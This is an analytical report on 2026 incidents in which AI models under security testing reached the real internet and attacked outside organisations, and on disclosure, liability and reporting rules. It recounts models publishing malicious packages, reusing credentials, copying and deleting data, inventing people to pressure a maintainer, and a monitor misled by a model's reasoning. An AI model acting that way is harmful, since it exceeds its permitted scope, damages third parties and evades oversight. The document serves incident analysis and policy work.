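Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry that programmers download code from. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

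In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed. They showed a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. It published these results in early September and also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk from the company it attacked and had deleted records.

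### Was it the contractor's fault or the model's?

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because Claude had been working from false information. Constantin (2026) took a similar view in September in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. She argues that the incidents came from one misconfigured test environment, so they were a problem of managing suppliers rather than of four developers losing control of their models.

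Anthropic's later experiments make that distinction hard to maintain. Researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran parts of it. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

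The developer deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but its first account was more favorable to its own product than the evidence justified. Other developers' early statements may also be too favorable.

Irregular and Anthropic both made mistakes in setting up the tests. Irregular ran the machines and chose a supposedly fictional name that belonged to somebody real. Anthropic wrote instructions that told Claude it was offline but did not say which systems it could attack. Anthropic also had records of the January break-in for about seven months before noticing the break-in.

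It is less clear how the connection came to be open. OpenAI and Irregular both describe it as unintended. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said that the test environment had internet access for the sake of realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In its July statement, Anthropic blames a "misconfiguration" in one place and a "misunderstanding" in another. Irregular is mainly to blame if an engineer chose a wrong setting, but the companies share the blame if each assumed that the other had dealt with the connection.

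### Who told whom

Anthropic says it found the first three incidents itself on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. In September, Irregular said that all "relevant labs were notified in late July" (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), which sounds as though Irregular discovered the problem and warned its clients.

These accounts can all be true if the news from Anthropic led Irregular to check its other clients' tests, which seems the most likely explanation. Irregular's statement would then be accurate about OpenAI, Meta and Google but leave out that Irregular first learned of the problem from a client.

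| Developer | Outsiders its models broke into | How it found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and others in the January incident | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July, and early September for the January incident |
| OpenAI | One website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One company | Irregular told it in late July | Early August |
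| Google | Three companies | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

OpenAI published its statement six days after hearing from Irregular. The company said that Irregular had found no impact beyond the affected website's own data and was continuing its audit, and that the affected third parties knew about the incident.

Meta confirmed that a mistake by its evaluator had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The Information reported that the model had also altered the company's internal systems. According to Robinson, Meta had not confirmed this or published a full report by 10 August.

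Google confirmed its three incidents, which happened in May, only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. In one, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials left in a public repository. Google said its team had contacted the affected companies and that Gemini stopped each time it identified a target as real. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026).

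Google's best defence is that it told the companies that needed to know. The public already knew about Irregular's faulty environment, and a full account might have helped criminals find the victims. But Google could have disclosed Gemini's involvement in August without identifying anyone. During the seven weeks between Anthropic's announcement and Google's, people judging how far to trust outside testing lacked a full list of the affected developers and the break-ins.

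The earlier delay was probably worse for the victims. For at least two months, the companies that Gemini entered in May could fix the weakness only if they found it themselves. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-in, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected OpenAI's agents itself and began to contain them.

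### When testers allow internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident in the same week. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

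AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere.

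In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, doing unpaid safety work for a government test they did not know existed. AISI found that no harm resulted, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public. The two companies' models therefore did not fail entirely separately, which is awkward for any tester that serves several developers.

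AISI quickly stopped the tests and, according to the legal news service Out-Law, briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre the same day. OpenAI, whose model was involved, did not hear until 3 August, the day before AISI published. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publication, and together they notified the users the model had interacted with.

Similar incidents continued in October, when agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three separate events, none of which gave anyone access to private data. The test was an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so safety rules that cover only hacking tests are too narrow.

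### Who has to pay

A contract between a developer and a tester may include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Robinson notes that nobody outside the companies knows what Irregular's contracts say about this. A contractor's indemnity is worth only as much as the contractor can afford to pay. Investors reportedly valued Irregular at $450 million in September 2025, which could be less than the cost of a serious break-in at a bank or hospital.

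The contract between the developer and the tester does not bind the companies that a model breaks into. Those companies could sue either or both for negligence, and leave the two to settle who pays. They would have to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused them a loss. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to companies that have no relationship with the defendant, so a small firm that spent a week changing passwords might recover nothing.

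A criminal case would be harder, because laws against hacking generally require intent, and neither Irregular nor its clients meant to enter a real company's systems. A company that learned of the open connection and kept running the tests would have a much weaker defence.

### Who has to be told

If reviewers' copies of ChatGPT conversations leaked from a contractor, the GDPR would require the contractor, as a processor, to tell OpenAI "without undue delay". OpenAI would then have to report the breach to the data protection authority, if possible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to users was high, OpenAI would also have to tell them.

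European regulators generally treat a data controller as aware of a breach once its processor, here the contractor, has informed it. A contractor that reports late therefore delays the controller's own reporting deadline, although it breaks its duty to report promptly. To limit this delay, contracts often require the contractor to report within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

Contractors sometimes also have to report breaches themselves. Mercor decides what to collect from its applicants, so it would normally be the controller for interview recordings of any applicant the regulation protects.

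The European Commission's proposals of November 2025 would relax these rules. Companies would have 96 hours to report a breach, and would have to report only those likely to cause a high risk. The longer deadline seems harmless, but the higher threshold would let companies leave more breaches unreported.

None of this applies to secrets that aren't personal data. The list of suspected cheats at Scale was personal data, but Google's manuals were not. If a contractor loses a benchmark's answer key or the design of a safety filter, the developer is entitled to be told only if the contract or a more specific law requires it.

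The law protects third parties least. If a model copies a company's customer database during a test, the company must itself report the breach, but its 72-hour deadline starts only when it learns of the breach. If the tester says nothing, the company and its customers may never find out.

Newer AI laws require reports to governments instead. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the authorities, and its Code of Practice gives signatories five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the theft of a few hundred database rows would probably not count. Neither law requires the developer to warn the company whose database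 was breached.

General negligence law may help, since someone who creates a danger often has to take reasonable steps to prevent further harm. A court could decide that these steps include a prompt warning, but the victim can only make that argument after discovering the break-in some other way. A specific duty would be clearer, such as a duty to tell any identifiable outsider within 72 hours and hand over the relevant logs. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after identifying the incidents, so such a deadline seems achievable.

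### Network isolation and checks before a test

The most useful remedy is to write down who must keep the test machines off the internet. Anthropic has partly adopted this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it says it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, a test machine may connect only to the model itself, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests after the incidents and resumed them with these practices in place.

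The practices also change what testers tell the model. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false and the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. Testers should also state which systems the model may attack and confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often try other methods when the intended one is broken. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.

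Other organisations have promised more than they have published. In August OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and incident reporting. AISI said it was building tighter network controls and would require staff to justify internet access each time. Irregular says it has fixed all known problems on its side, and Google says its testing partner has changed its processes.

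Nobody has announced independent checks that test machines are offline before each run. Anthropic asks testers to check their own environments, but Irregular presumably believed its machines were offline. An engineer from the developer or another firm could check in minutes by trying to reach the internet from inside the test machine. In a long series of tests, the engineer should repeat this after every change to the set-up.

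Monitoring during the run is the next safeguard. Anthropic has built a system that blocks an escape attempt and alerts a person. It also asks its testers to monitor their runs. But the type of monitor matters. Anthropic found that one of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A closed network connection avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on a judgement about the model's reasoning.

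### Access and deletion

Contractors should get only the access that their task requires. Developers accept this in principle but apply it unevenly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A specialist who tests a model's knowledge of biology may need unfiltered answers, but somebody who rates the tone of its emails does not. Scale took a basic step to limit access when it switched off public links, after journalists had found the documents.

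Proof of deletion is still a proposal. A contractor could give its client a signed list of what it deleted and when, and an auditor could check for leftover copies. This would not have stopped the attack on Mercor, but deleting data such as interview recordings leaves less for hackers to steal.

Test logs need to be kept longer. Anthropic could identify the January break-in in August only because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the victims might never have learned who had broken in. A sensible contract would require early deletion of identity documents, recordings and unused client files, but secure storage of test logs for a year or more.

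### Sharing warnings and spreading the work

Irregular's clients learned about a common fault through separate private messages, and the public learned through separate announcements. A shared notice would have been faster and clearer. Within a day or two of finding a fault, a tester could tell all its clients what had failed, which dates were affected and what to look for in their own records. It could publish a version without victims' names soon afterwards. No such system exists for AI testing contractors. However, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, so four of the developers concerned already have a channel they could extend. Irregular also promised a white paper on safer testing, which would help prevent failures but would not provide urgent warnings.

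Developers could also use more than one contractor. Many do, but few firms can test a frontier model's hacking ability, so developers often hire the same ones. Dividing the data among several contractors makes each leak smaller but makes leaks more frequent. Suppose each contractor has a 5% chance of a breach in any year. A developer that gives all its data to one firm has a 5% chance of losing everything. If it divides the data equally among four firms whose risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴), but each breach exposes only a quarter of the data. The expected amount of data lost is the same, so dividing it is worthwhile if losing everything would be much more than four times as bad as losing a quarter.

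The risks may not be independent either, because four contractors can all rely on the same free software, as thousands of companies relied on LiteLLM. Sharing a contractor also had one advantage, because after Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents, Irregular could check its other clients' tests and warn OpenAI within two days. If there had been four separate testers, Google might still not know what Gemini did in May.

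## What disclosure does to trust

Warning a business partner privately, as Anthropic warned Irregular, is a separate decision from telling the public, because other companies want to know whether they can safely share data again, while the public wants to know whether to believe a developer's safety claims.

These two kinds of trust can conflict because business partners value discretion. Epoch AI kept quiet about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, as its contract required. That made it a reliable partner for OpenAI, but Epoch then had to apologise to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. A contractor that announced every fault immediately would please the public but might frighten its clients, who could not be sure what it would reveal next.

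Disclosure doesn't always win back a partner. Customers left Scale AI because Meta had bought nearly half of the company, and publishing all of Scale's security rules would not have changed Meta's stake.

### What followed each disclosure

In the table, "none shown" means no public evidence links a consequence to the disclosure. There may have been private consequences, such as a client choosing another supplier.

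| Case | Who revealed it | Delay | Documented consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama's work for OpenAI | TIME | About 11 months after the work ended | None shown for OpenAI |
| OpenAI's role in FrontierMath | Epoch in part, then a LessWrong post | About two months after the launch | Epoch apologised and changed its disclosure rules |
| Scale's open documents | Business Insider | Unknown | Scale switched off public links |
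| Cannes | WIRED | About 10 months after the August 2025 round | None shown |
| Mercor's breach | Mercor and the hackers | Weeks | Meta paused its work with Mercor |
| Project Lily | 404 Media | Unknown | Two users filed a proposed class action |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Less than three weeks | METR investigated, and US and EU regulators demanded information |
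| Claude's break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Six days after it found the first three | US and EU regulators demanded information |
| Gemini's break-ins during tests | The Wall Street Journal | About four months | None shown |
| The AI Security Institute's escaped agents | The institute | Seven days | None shown, apart from the institute's own new controls |

Mercor's is the only case here in which a client publicly stopped work because of what was revealed, and even that did not seem to deter investors. Business partners seem fairly forgiving, perhaps because few firms can do this work.

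Journalists revealed half of these cases, and where the delay is known it was at least four months. Organisations that reported their own problems usually did so within days or weeks of finding them. This comparison makes organisations look a little better than they are, since the table can't include problems that a company has successfully hidden.

OpenAI's disclosure in the Hugging Face case was also less voluntary than it looks. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion and alerted the authorities before anyone knew that the models were OpenAI's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI could choose whether to identify itself, but it could not keep the attack secret.

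### Experiments on admitting bad news first

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing bad news about yourself before somebody else does. Kipling Williams and colleagues (1993) tested it in mock trials and found that damaging evidence hurt a party less if its own lawyer mentioned it first. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that participants rated an organisation as more credible if it broke the news of its own crisis, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe (2014) found in three experiments that people trusted a company more, and were more willing to choose its products, if they learned of a problem from the company rather than from a third party.

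These studies compare confession with exposure, but a company can also say nothing and hope not to be found out. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) come closer to testing that choice in 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI in their work. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who said nothing. Trust fell further when a third party exposed it.

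The benefit of confessing may also disappear if people see the confession as a tactic. In a 2003 study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told mock jurors why the other side had volunteered the bad news. Developers should expect their critics to describe disclosures as a tactic too.

These results probably apply to AI developers in direction, but the size of the effect may differ. Participants typically read about one problem at a company they had no stake in and answered questions straight away. Unlike those participants, readers of an AI incident report have reason to wonder whether they have been told everything, because the developer usually holds the logs. For example, Anthropic's first account of its break-ins missed one incident and included claims about the model's beliefs that the company later withdrew. Nobody has tested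 how many such corrections people will accept before they stop giving a developer credit for honesty.

### Audits, labels and polls

Some evidence suggests that outside checks raise trust. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels for AI. The labels increased people's stated trust and their willingness to use a system, especially when the stakes were high. The University of Queensland and KPMG published a survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries in 2023, in which three quarters said assurance mechanisms such as independent checks would make them more willing to trust an AI system.

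People's responses to a hypothetical label are weak evidence of how they would react to a real audit of OpenAI, which might contain bad news and several redactions. A good audit should lower trust in a company that doesn't deserve it.

More detail does not always increase trust. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course whose software adjusted the grades they gave one another. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but a short explanation of how it worked restored their trust. Showing them the raw grades as well removed the benefit. It would be better for a developer to publish a clear summary and give the full data to people who can check it than to publish only a short, reassuring summary.

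Polls show that public trust was low to begin with. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Of the AI experts Pew surveyed, 55% said the same, so expertise did not bring much more confidence. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31% of Americans trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. In another Gallup survey that year, 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

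The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

All of these polls predate the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show how those incidents affected trust. Their questions are also about "AI" or "businesses" in general. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require asking the same people about named developers before and after an incident, and checking whether they had heard of it, since many people who use a chatbot every day have probably never heard of Irregular.

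Regulators nonetheless expect disclosure to build trust. The European Commission lists public trust among the aims of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. This expectation cannot be tested yet, because the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives a delayed start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk rules.

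### What developers disclose about data work

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they make public. Developers can submit a report about their flagship model. If they don't, the researchers look for the information themselves. The researchers then score the developer and let it respond.

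The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, whose average score was 41. IBM got 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since changed many of the questions, so the fall partly reflects a harder test.

Developers have disclosed little about data work from the start. The first edition, in 2023, had seven questions on it, such as where the workers live, who employs them and what they earn. On average, developers satisfied only 17% of them. The 2025 edition gave OpenAI no credit for disclosing its data sources or its instructions to workers, so a reader cannot learn which firms supply OpenAI's data or whether those firms warn workers about disturbing material.

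The index measures what developers disclose, not how they behave. A developer that disclosed paying workers $2 an hour would score one point higher on that item than one that paid well but didn't say so. The index also offers little sign that customers reward openness, since far more people use ChatGPT than any IBM product. It is still useful because employees who want their company to publish more can cite its public score.

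### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Constantin (2026) notes in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* that the confirmation came a day after President Trump's AI safety accord.

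On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency can therefore compare what each company told customers with the company's own records. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

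On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

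The FTC's powers contain no exemption for research, but consumer law is a poor fit for a break-in during a test. The victims were other organisations, most of which were not customers deceived by an advertisement. The agency could argue that a company broke a promise to test carefully, or that it caused harm that people had no way to avoid. The first argument creates a perverse incentive for companies to promise less.

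*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an evaluator, and Curi's source said that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow. This affects trust between companies, because a developer that gives an evaluator 1,300 transcripts has to consider that a regulator may ask the evaluator for them, even if a confidentiality agreement covers them. The public might well benefit from that, but a cautious company lawyer would advise sharing fewer transcripts next time, or insisting that evaluators read them on the company's premises without taking copies.

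### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission can fine developers of the most powerful models up to 3% of annual sales, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the office documents voluntarily after the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Commission had also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss models that escape control.

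Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had hit any organisations based in the EU.

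The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

The weakest of the several replies to this is probably that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model that attacks a real company is operating in those conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape does not qualify.

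A better argument is that Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from the models' *development*, as well as from their sale and use. This duty would mean very little if everything before release were exempt. The argument also seems close to a theory that people familiar with the Commission's thinking described to Bloomberg, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

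The answer may also depend on the model. The exemption is hard to apply to a model that was already on sale when it was tested, and easier to apply to one that was never released. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act. A company may be putting a model into service when its own staff use it for real work. One of the Act's recitals suggests that purely internal uses are not covered, but only if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights.

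The dispute affects disclosure because Article 55 also contains the duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it had to, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the law required even this report. If the exemption covers testing, the next company whose model breaks out of a test could lawfully choose not to tell the Commission.

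### Does punishing disclosure teach silence?

The table gives some support to companies' fear of being punished for honesty. Anthropic and OpenAI described their own incidents and received demands from two governments. Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper had reported them, and nobody has publicly identified it as a target of either inquiry. A lawyer at another developer could easily but wrongly conclude that it is safer to keep incidents quiet.

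But the cases aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was more serious than anything Google is known to have done. Anthropic had also angered the White House, whose AI task force accused it of "fraudulent" use of government systems. The FTC says more demands are coming, and Virkkunen said the first European requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, a group that could include Google. It would help if both regulators said publicly that they are asking the same questions of companies that stayed quiet.

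A related complaint is that enforcement follows the news. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (2026) that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" and should cover the full range of risks, including those to fundamental rights. A company that mishandles its contract workers' data may never make headlines the way companies that disclose dramatic incidents do.

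Whether punishment discourages disclosure depends on what happens to companies that hide things. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a developer 10 points, in lost trust or money, and that exposure by somebody else costs 25. Silence then pays if the chance of exposure is below 40% (10 ÷ 25). These figures are invented, but they show how different penalties change the decision:

- If a regulator adds 10 points to the cost of every incident, silence pays below 57% (20 ÷ 35).
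- If it adds 10 points for a reported incident and 40 for a hidden one, silence pays below 31% (20 ÷ 65).
- If it adds nothing for a reported incident and 40 for a hidden one, silence pays below 15% (10 ÷ 65).

A regulator can punish a company that reports its own incident and still encourage reporting, as long as it punishes concealment much more. The objection does hold when the penalties for reporting and concealment are equal, because equal penalties make silence more attractive than it would be with no penalties at all.

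Outside the AI industry, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied a US programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own breaches of environmental law. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if inspectors had recently visited them or taken action against them, so the offer of leniency worked best where companies had reason to fear getting caught.

In AI testing, the chance of getting caught may be low because victims can fail to notice a break-in, as at least two of Claude's victims did. Employees can raise that chance by speaking up, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage them.

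Disclosure can change a company's behavior even when no penalty follows. Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and wrote new rules for testers before either regulator sent a formal demand. Embarrassment and the fear of future regulation can have some of the effect of a fine. But Anthropic chose which changes to make, and nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether they were enough.

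### Protected reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report mistakes, but they were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. It removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. It has received more than two million reports.

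A pilot who reports a violation within 10 days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot cannot rely on it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years.

Under a separate scheme for airlines, the FAA will normally waive the fine if an airline reports its own violation before the agency discovers it, stops it immediately and carries out a lasting fix that the FAA has approved. This seems to address both sides of the argument, provided that the inspector is willing to enforce the conditions. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes. Even after telling the FAA, it kept flying them for days with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. Two other inspectors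 took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

Hospitals offer a different model, in which the people harmed also benefit. The University of Michigan's health system began to tell patients about medical errors and offer compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling in Michigan anyway. Still, it suggests that an organisation can admit its mistakes and pay for them without being ruined.

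The existing rules for AI borrow only a little from these schemes. The EU's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps, but the office that receives the report can also fine the company, the same arrangement that discouraged pilots from reporting. In the United States, the White House task force announced in October that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately, but Curi's account mentions no protection for those that do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, and that no earlier study had compared in depth when each reporting design is appropriate.

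NASA's scheme would not work for every AI incident. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so removing a name hides who made the report. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a report that a model had escaped from a test and attacked a major software host would identify its developer almost at once. Confidential reporting is better suited to near misses, such as when an engineer finds a test machine connected to the internet before any model has used it. A body without the power to fine could collect these reports from developers, contractors and individual workers, and warn everyone else using the same set-up.

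Actual break-ins need something closer to the airlines' scheme, with a duty to the victim added. A developer or contractor could avoid a fine, though it would still have to compensate the victim, if it told the victim and the regulator within a few days, handed over the logs and let an outsider check the repair. The regulator would publish a short account once the weakness was fixed, so the public would not have to rely on the company's version. A company that hid a break-in would face a much larger fine. The scheme should cover contractors directly, because Irregular and Mercor may learn of a problem before their clients do, and a contractor that fears losing its largest customer has a strong reason to keep quiet.
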